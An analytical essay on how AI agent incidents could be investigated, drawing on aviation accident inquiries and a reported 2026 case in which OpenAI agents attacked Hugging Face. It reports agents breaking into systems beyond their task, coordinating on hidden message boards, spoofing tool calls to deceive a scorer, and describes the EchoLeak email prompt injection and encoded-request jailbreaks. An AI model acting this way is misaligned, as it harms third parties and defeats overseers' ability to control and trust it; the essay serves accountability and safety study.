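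In the fourth step, investigators might then find factors that don't belong to a single row of the table. For example, they might learn that the people who maintained the refund program never spoke to those who looked after the database, and that the shop had dropped its confirmation step after the first month because nothing had gone wrong.

The same questions apply to OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let its evaluation continue after an alert. An investigator using CAST would ask what the on-call staff knew, what they thought the alert meant, and why the message board did not seem a reason to stop the evaluation.

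An investigator looking for one root cause might have stopped at the shop's configuration file. Correcting the address would be sensible, but the agent could still delete something important the next time somebody gave it access to live data. MIT's teaching notes, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, call the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction". They warn that it gives an illusion of control and usually directs attention to operators or technical failures, so organisations keep having the same accident.

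### Whether to rank the factors

Critics often object that such an analysis produces a long list of factors without showing which matter most. The shop has a limited budget, and a report with 20 causes may help everyone on the list avoid responsibility.

Causes often don't have fixed shares of the blame that can be ranked. Suppose that, in replays, the agent deletes the table in 20% of runs under the original conditions, in 5% with clearer instructions alone, and in 2% with a neutral table name alone. The two reductions, 15 and 18 percentage points, add up to 33, more than the original 20, because many of the deletions needed both the original instructions and the original table name.

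But the shop can still use the figures to rank the remedies, and it can also consider their cost and what other accidents each one would prevent. The ATSB similarly rates safety issues by the future risk they pose. For the airliner that pitched down, it rated a flaw in the flight-control software as "significant" and the sensor fault that exposed it as "minor", although both were necessary for the accident.

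The NTSB, by contrast, separates the probable cause of an accident from contributing factors, and in the Tempe crash it put the operator first. That ranking would have been a poor guide to who could prevent the next crash, and the NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle authorities.

The objection still applies to a CAST report that ends with an unsorted list. Investigators should at least say which recommendations are urgent and how strong the evidence is for each factor behind them.

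### Factors in an AI agent's failure

Ezell and colleagues adapt these methods to AI agents. They treat an incident as a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, the step closest to the harm. Investigators need different evidence for each kind of factor.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Possible example at the shop | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
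| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | An update made the model less likely to ask questions | Change logs, the system prompt, harness logs, access to the model |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, information | The instruction was vague and the database tool hid a warning | The user's prompt, the text the agent retrieved, the tool's replies, errors and state |
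| Cognitive error | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action | The agent saw the refund program but missed its link to the table | Reasoning text, outputs and actions |

Their main worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker use a malicious email to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The system factor was that the harness caught neither the harmful instructions coming in nor the confidential data going out. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is still unknown. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have complied knowingly.

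Ezell and colleagues ask for the activity logs and reasoning text that could settle this, and also for documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair. The documentation would help investigators judge whether the repair dealt with the cause or only blocked one version of the email.

In this example, the framework is useful because it turns an unexplained event into specific requests for records. But the term "cognitive error" may not explain anything. If an agent obeys a malicious email and an investigator reports a "failure of understanding", the investigator may only be restating the outcome in psychological language.

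Ezell and colleagues partly anticipate this. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour, and call them an analytic category that suggests hypotheses. One example is models that refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when the request is encoded. They classify this as a failure of understanding, and connect it with models that succeed at a task in English but fail at it in another language. The label is useful here because it predicts that other superficial changes of wording will also cause trouble.

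A model that gives a useful answer to an encoded request has evidently decoded it. It may have understood the request, but its training to refuse may not have covered that format. Investigators can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the model misunderstood the request or wasn't trained to refuse it in that format, and the two causes need different fixes.

A cognitive label becomes an explanation when investigators can use it to predict the result of a test. If the shop's agent overlooked the refund program, placing the program's code directly before the decision should reduce deletions. If it saw the code but missed the connection, a sentence stating that refunds depend on the table should help more. If neither change reduces deletions, the investigator should suspect the agent's decision-making. Until somebody runs such tests, a report should present "failure of understanding" as a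 hypothesis.

Ezell and colleagues draw on methods that begin with organisational practices, but their framework's list of factors doesn't cover management failures such as ignoring an alert or restarting a test too early. An investigator could use their categories for the agent and CAST for the people and companies around it.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. Two minutes later the flight-control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most of the people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

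The ATSB established how false readings caused the dive. The computers compared the three units' measurements of the angle at which the wings met the air. If a reading from unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. This was the only known case of the flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340.

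The false readings were harder to explain. The unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, for example by marking an altitude as an angle. There were only three known occurrences, two of them in the same unit. If the more than 8,000 units in service had all been equally prone to the fault, the chance of two or more occurrences in one unit would have been at most about 3 in 8,000. The ATSB reasonably concluded that the affected units had some hardware weakness.

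The ATSB reported that the exact mechanism that triggered the weakness "could not be determined". Investigators tested or analysed software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including transmissions from a naval station near the flight path, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but they had too little evidence to tell.

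Eight days after the accident, before the cause was known, Airbus issued a procedure for crews to switch off a unit that showed certain signs of the fault. When the fault occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. The event also showed that the procedure had not stopped the unit from sending another kind of data, so Airbus revised it the following month.

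Airbus then redesigned the software to reject inconsistent readings, and by November 2009 all of the airline's A330s had an interim version. This fix did not require knowing why the readings were false. The maker of the air data unit, however, could do little to prevent the fault without knowing its mechanism, so it improved the unit's ability to detect such faults.

The investigation also gives a reason to be cautious about repairs, because Airbus had introduced the software flaw in the early 1990s while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. Its safety checks covered the kinds of sensor failure that engineers knew about, and nobody had seen this one.

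The sensor fault first occurred in 2006, and the ATSB thought there had been good reasons not to investigate it further. The crew had switched the unit off, the flight controls had behaved normally, and the unit later passed its tests. In hindsight the fault looks like a missed warning, and investigators who know how an incident ended can easily expect too much of the people who saw its early signs.

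### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. After 21 months, the NTSB published *United Airlines Flight 585, Boeing 737-291, N999UA* (1992), whose full title attributes the crash to "undetermined reasons". The NTSB later recounted that it had two leading explanations, a fault in the controls that turn the nose left or right and an unusually severe atmospheric disturbance, but no conclusive evidence for either.

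A second 737, USAir Flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994 and killed 132 people. In June 1996 the crew of a third, Eastwind Flight 517, had trouble controlling their aircraft but landed safely. This was especially valuable to investigators because they could interview the crew and examine an intact aircraft. The NTSB found that Eastwind's rudder had moved right when the captain commanded left.

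Laboratory tests showed a possible mechanism. A valve with two sliding parts, one inside the other, controlled the flow of hydraulic fluid to the rudder. If the outer part jammed, the inner part could travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way. The rudder would then move opposite to the pilot's command and stay there as long as the pilot kept pushing the pedal. In one test, engineers chilled the unit and fed it hot fluid, which made the outer part expand and jam, reversing the rudder.

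In *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), the NTSB concluded that such a reversal was the most likely cause of the USAir crash. It gave the same explanation for the other two events and revised its report on United 585 in 2001, ten years after that crash.

Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, were not convinced that the valve had jammed, according to the FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7*. Boeing pointed out that metal particles caught in the valve would have left marks, and that microscopic examination had found none. It also argued that the laboratory temperatures were far more extreme than any the parts would meet in flight. The FAA could not rule out a jam, but it saw no conclusive evidence that one had occurred.

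The NTSB answered these serious objections by arguing that a jam could occur without leaving obvious physical evidence. This may be true, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, so the NTSB needed other evidence to support it. It used flight simulations, cockpit recordings and an analysis of what the pilots could have done, and found them all consistent with a reversal. One design flaw could also explain all three events, whereas the alternatives needed a separate explanation for each. Given this evidence, "most likely" seems an appropriate level of confidence.

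The FAA required a repair despite the disagreement. The NTSB had issued 22 recommendations about the rudder and pilot training in 1996 and 1997, before it reached its finding. In 1999 it asked for an engineering board to search the whole rudder system for possible failures, whether or not they had caused these accidents. The FAA set up the board that year, and in 2002 it ordered airlines to install a redesigned system, even though it had not accepted that the cause was known.

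Better records might have shortened the inquiry. The 737s' flight recorders did not store how hard the pilots pushed the pedals. That information would have helped to distinguish a pilot's mistake from a mechanical reversal. The NTSB complained that the FAA's slowness in requiring better recorders had "significantly hampered" investigators.

### From aircraft to AI agents

AI investigators could immediately start stating their confidence in each link of an explanation separately, since a single "likely" for the whole chain hides differences between the links. The ATSB thought the Qantas fault had almost certainly occurred in the processor module and had probably involved mislabelled data, but it reached no conclusion about the trigger. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could similarly describe the agents' use of a shared message board as established, the claim that unsolvable tasks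 led agents to the board as probable, and the claim that rewards in training produced their willingness to break rules as plausible but untested.

The aviation cases also support acting at whichever link in the causal chain investigators understand best. OpenAI can close its agents' routes to the internet without knowing why they tried to get out. But until it knows why, OpenAI, like the sensor's manufacturer, can only detect or contain the behaviour, and it may train the same tendency into its next model.

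Old cases should also stay open. Anthropic revisited one in September 2026, when it withdrew its earlier explanation of why its models had attacked real targets. The NTSB could return to the United Flight 585 case because it could compare the old records with new events and tests. AI developers would need to keep checkpoints, harnesses and transcripts for years to do the same.

Time is a greater obstacle in AI investigations than in aviation. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a finding that takes five or ten years can still save lives. AI developers may replace a model within months. Anthropic's four incidents between January and July 2026 involved four different models or versions. A finding about one checkpoint may not apply to its successor, so findings about training methods, permissions and test procedures stay useful for longer.

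Comparable cases are also scarce. AI investigators have an advantage in that they can run thousands of identical copies of a checkpoint. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, tools, instructions and everything it has read, and two incidents rarely share all of these. Identical copies also weaken redundancy, because three copies of the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas the A330 had two healthy air data units beside the faulty one.

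The most fundamental difference is that a model may recognise a test and act differently, while a valve on a test bench will not. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a valve. Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified their tool calls, a problem that did not arise with the 737 rudder.

An agent can also search for the holes in Reason's layers. Suppose a set of defences stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. An aircraft that meets the danger once is fairly safe. But if 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and it can tell the others how on a shared message board. For such agents, investigators should ask how a persistent opponent could exploit the holes, as well as how often the holes would line up by accident.

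## Who investigates, with what access, and who must be told

Federal law gives the NTSB a right to the evidence after an air crash, but the METR team had no such right in July 2026. It saw the transcripts because OpenAI invited it in, under conditions OpenAI set.

### An inquiry by agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July, eight days after disclosing its part in the intrusion. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions:

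1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

METR had published close equivalents of the first six a day earlier, in a proposal for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

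OpenAI also set the start and end dates of the period covered. It told Wijk and colleagues that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates are sensible for an account of that attack, but they leave out the message boards of May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free API credits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

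OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the two sides tried to agree on wording that described each removal. The report also opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, to protect its intellectual property. The team's private report to the company had more than 100, and the team paraphrased some of the others in the public version. A paraphrase is a poor substitute when a finding depends on an agent's exact words. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

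### What each visit added

| Visit | Evidence | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first; about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries later | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | A better picture of how agents reasoned about ethics, but not of how well they coordinated |
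| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Agents had spoofed tool calls; the team could also trace messages to their authors and date the large joint projects |

OpenAI originally planned only the first visit. On 3 August the team proposed collecting much broader data, but offered to continue without it as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would have taken substantial time. OpenAI offered the third visit on 12 August, after its own check confirmed that the transcripts were far from complete.

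Without that visit, the report would have missed the spoofed tool calls. OpenAI deserves credit for widening the access, but the discovery depended on a voluntary decision by the company under investigation.

### Independence without a right of access

Wijk and colleagues think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

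The admission is unusually frank, but honesty alone can't solve the problem it describes. Investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to soften their wording, even if nobody asks them to.

US Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticised the arrangement in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, so the complaint is largely accurate. Blumenthal also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. An inquiry into one attack could not show how far such activity had spread.

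In a letter, Senator Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests, and when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. OpenAI had promised that the committee would oversee the company's own review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI is not obliged to answer a letter from one senator.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's technical report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from employees. The criticism about the models is only partly fair, because OpenAI quoted some of the agents' reasoning in the summary it published the same day. The lack of employees' reasoning is more serious, because the public still doesn't know why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue on 27 June, and the METR team had no mandate to ask.

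### How aviation investigators get access

Most countries investigate aircraft accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country where an accident happens must open an investigation. The investigating authority must be independent and have unhampered access to the wreckage and flight recorders. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative.

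Those countries can comment on the draft report, usually within 60 days. The authority either amends the draft or, if the country wishes, attaches the country's comments. This resembles OpenAI's chance to comment on the METR team's drafts, except that the countries have no right to delete anything.

In the United States, the NTSB can enter premises, inspect records, test equipment and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence or testimony. Its few hundred staff can't be experts on every aircraft, so the manufacturer, the airline and others with relevant knowledge supply engineers who help collect the facts. The NTSB calls this the party system. The parties may propose findings but take no part in the board's own analysis. They can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they can't release information without permission. In 2018 the board removed Tesla as a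 party to an investigation of a fatal crash because the company had published details of the case. Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

Both systems exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law also bars the use of the NTSB's final reports in lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts can still be used. Police and regulators can still run their own inquiries. Separating safety investigations from blame makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, but their employers still have interests to protect. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) warned that parties expecting lawsuits had a conflict of interest.

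The party system would suit AI investigations. The METR team needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and needed a version of OpenAI's model without the usual filters. As a party, a developer could provide the same help while an independent body chose the questions, the dates and what to publish.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer intrusions. A 2021 presidential order led to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a body within the Department of Homeland Security made up of officials and private-sector experts. Unlike the NTSB, it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

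The board could still achieve a lot by asking questions. In 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email, and Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably obtained the key. In March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, Microsoft corrected the explanation and acknowledged that it had not found the evidence needed to confirm it. Without those questions, the mistaken explanation might have stood for much longer. In its report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

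The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), an advocacy newsletter published in November, still describes the board as disbanded. The board was therefore not available to review the attack on Hugging Face.

### When lawyers direct the investigation

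OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the outside experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning its lawyers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine can both protect an expert's work for a lawyer from disclosure. The privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the doctrine covers material prepared because of expected litigation.

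OpenAI had good reason to involve lawyers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the agents' reported actions would probably have violated the main US computer crime law if a person had carried them out. Anything investigators wrote about the company's failures could become evidence against it.

Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A court or regulator can still demand the server logs, even if a lawyer has a copy. But the experts' analysis may stay secret, including the explanations they rejected and their criticism of the staff.

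Whether legal privilege protects an investigation's documents depends largely on who ordered the work and why. O'Melveny describes a case in which a defendant named Heppner used Claude to prepare defence arguments without his lawyers' involvement. The judge ruled that privilege did not protect the documents. But Consilium Law quotes the judge as adding that Claude might arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent if counsel had directed the work. That remark was not part of the ruling, but if other courts adopt it, a company could try to keep an AI model's analysis of incident transcripts secret by having its lawyers order the analysis.

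A lawyer's involvement does not always keep an investigation report confidential. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach, although its lawyers had directed the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

Trying to preserve privilege can also make an investigation worse. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers often tell forensic firms to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. Sharing a privileged report with outsiders can end the protection, so a company that gives one to an independent investigator may have to give it to the people suing the company too.

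There is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld findings for this reason, and OpenAI does admit several failures in its report. But it says only that CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", so outsiders can't tell which findings those were or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any others.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

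Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Chan, the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

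The accounts conflict over motive, but both would fit if Korbak's dismissal resulted from his telling METR something that OpenAI's policies did not allow him to share. In that case, the dispute would be about whether the policy was reasonable and whether dismissal was a fair response. Outsiders can't judge either question without the messages and the policy, and it is unclear whether the messages concerned the Hugging Face inquiry.

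The researchers fear that the way OpenAI has communicated about the dismissals will discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. This could affect future inquiries even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say may say very little. Before an inquiry starts, a developer could give its staff written rules on what they may tell investigators.

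California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, protects some employees who report serious dangers. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR.

### Reporting duties

SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents, as do New York's RAISE Act and two articles of the EU's AI Act.

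| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Power to inspect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | None for the office |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None from the reporting duty itself |
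| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and evaluate the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Yes, including documentation, training data and sometimes source code |

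California's definition has four parts. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This part excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

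The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the fourth part could easily apply. OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls to deceive a scorer, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could reasonably argue that the behaviour didn't increase catastrophic risk enough to qualify. The public may never learn whether a developer filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

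The definition of an incident may matter more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference after that point. Starting the 72 hours earlier could have helped much more. If they had started when OpenAI found the compromise of its Artifactory server on 5 July, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. But a compromised internal server would probably not have met the definition.

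In Europe, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines to Article 55, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is uncertain how these rules apply to the July incident, because OpenAI had released only one of the two models involved.

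Article 73 will have little practical effect until the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, but two of its provisions suit incidents whose cause is unknown. A provider must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would discourage a provider from retraining a model before anyone had examined it.

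None of the four provisions requires a developer to notify the victim of an attack by the developer's agents. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may be legally required to notify others before it knows whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. A duty to warn victims promptly would help them more than a confidential report to a state office.

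Officials in the United States can also use older powers to obtain evidence. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wanted to know whether the company's safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law. Such an inquiry may uncover useful records, but officials looking for a violation have no particular reason to establish why the model acted as it did, and the company has a strong reason to respond only through its lawyers.

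### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a permanent National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, that would review important systems before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate failures.

In his letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal calls for mandatory independent audits under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Senator Josh Hawley in 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. That requirement would solve the access problem, but the programme would mainly test models before deployment. An incident board would instead start from a particular event, and could also question staff, suppliers and victims.

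The board's staff could work on the developer's premises, as the METR team did, with the right to choose the experiments. The board then wouldn't need to remove the weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Developers could legitimately object to a copy being kept in a government office, since that would be one more copy that could be stolen.

Another objection is that AI companies employ most of the people who understand these models. Aviation has the same difficulty and handles it through the party system. That system works only if the board has enough experts of its own to recognise when a party is steering the investigation. The board would also need its own computing power and AI models from more than one developer.

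Speed is a harder problem. Under Annex 13, the international standard for aircraft accident investigations, a final report is due within a year if possible, and many take longer, which is slow for AI models that developers may replace within months. But a preliminary report is due within 30 days, and an AI investigation board could use one to publish urgent findings while it continued to study the causes.

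A board could also discourage some developers from looking for incidents if every search like Anthropic's review of its old transcripts led to a public investigation. Barring the use of the board's reports in lawsuits, as the law does for the NTSB's, would reduce that risk. Requiring developers to search would also help, because they could no longer avoid an investigation by not looking.

A board would need protection from the government as well. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed under a presidential order, so a new administration could dismiss all its members in a day. The NTSB is much harder to abolish because Congress created it by statute. That protection is incomplete, since President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair in 2025.

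Finally, a national board's powers would end at the border. If a Chinese developer's agent attacked an American company, a US board could inspect the victim's servers but could not demand the agent's transcripts from China. Annex 13 specifies in advance which country leads an investigation and which others may take part, but no equivalent agreement exists for AI agents.
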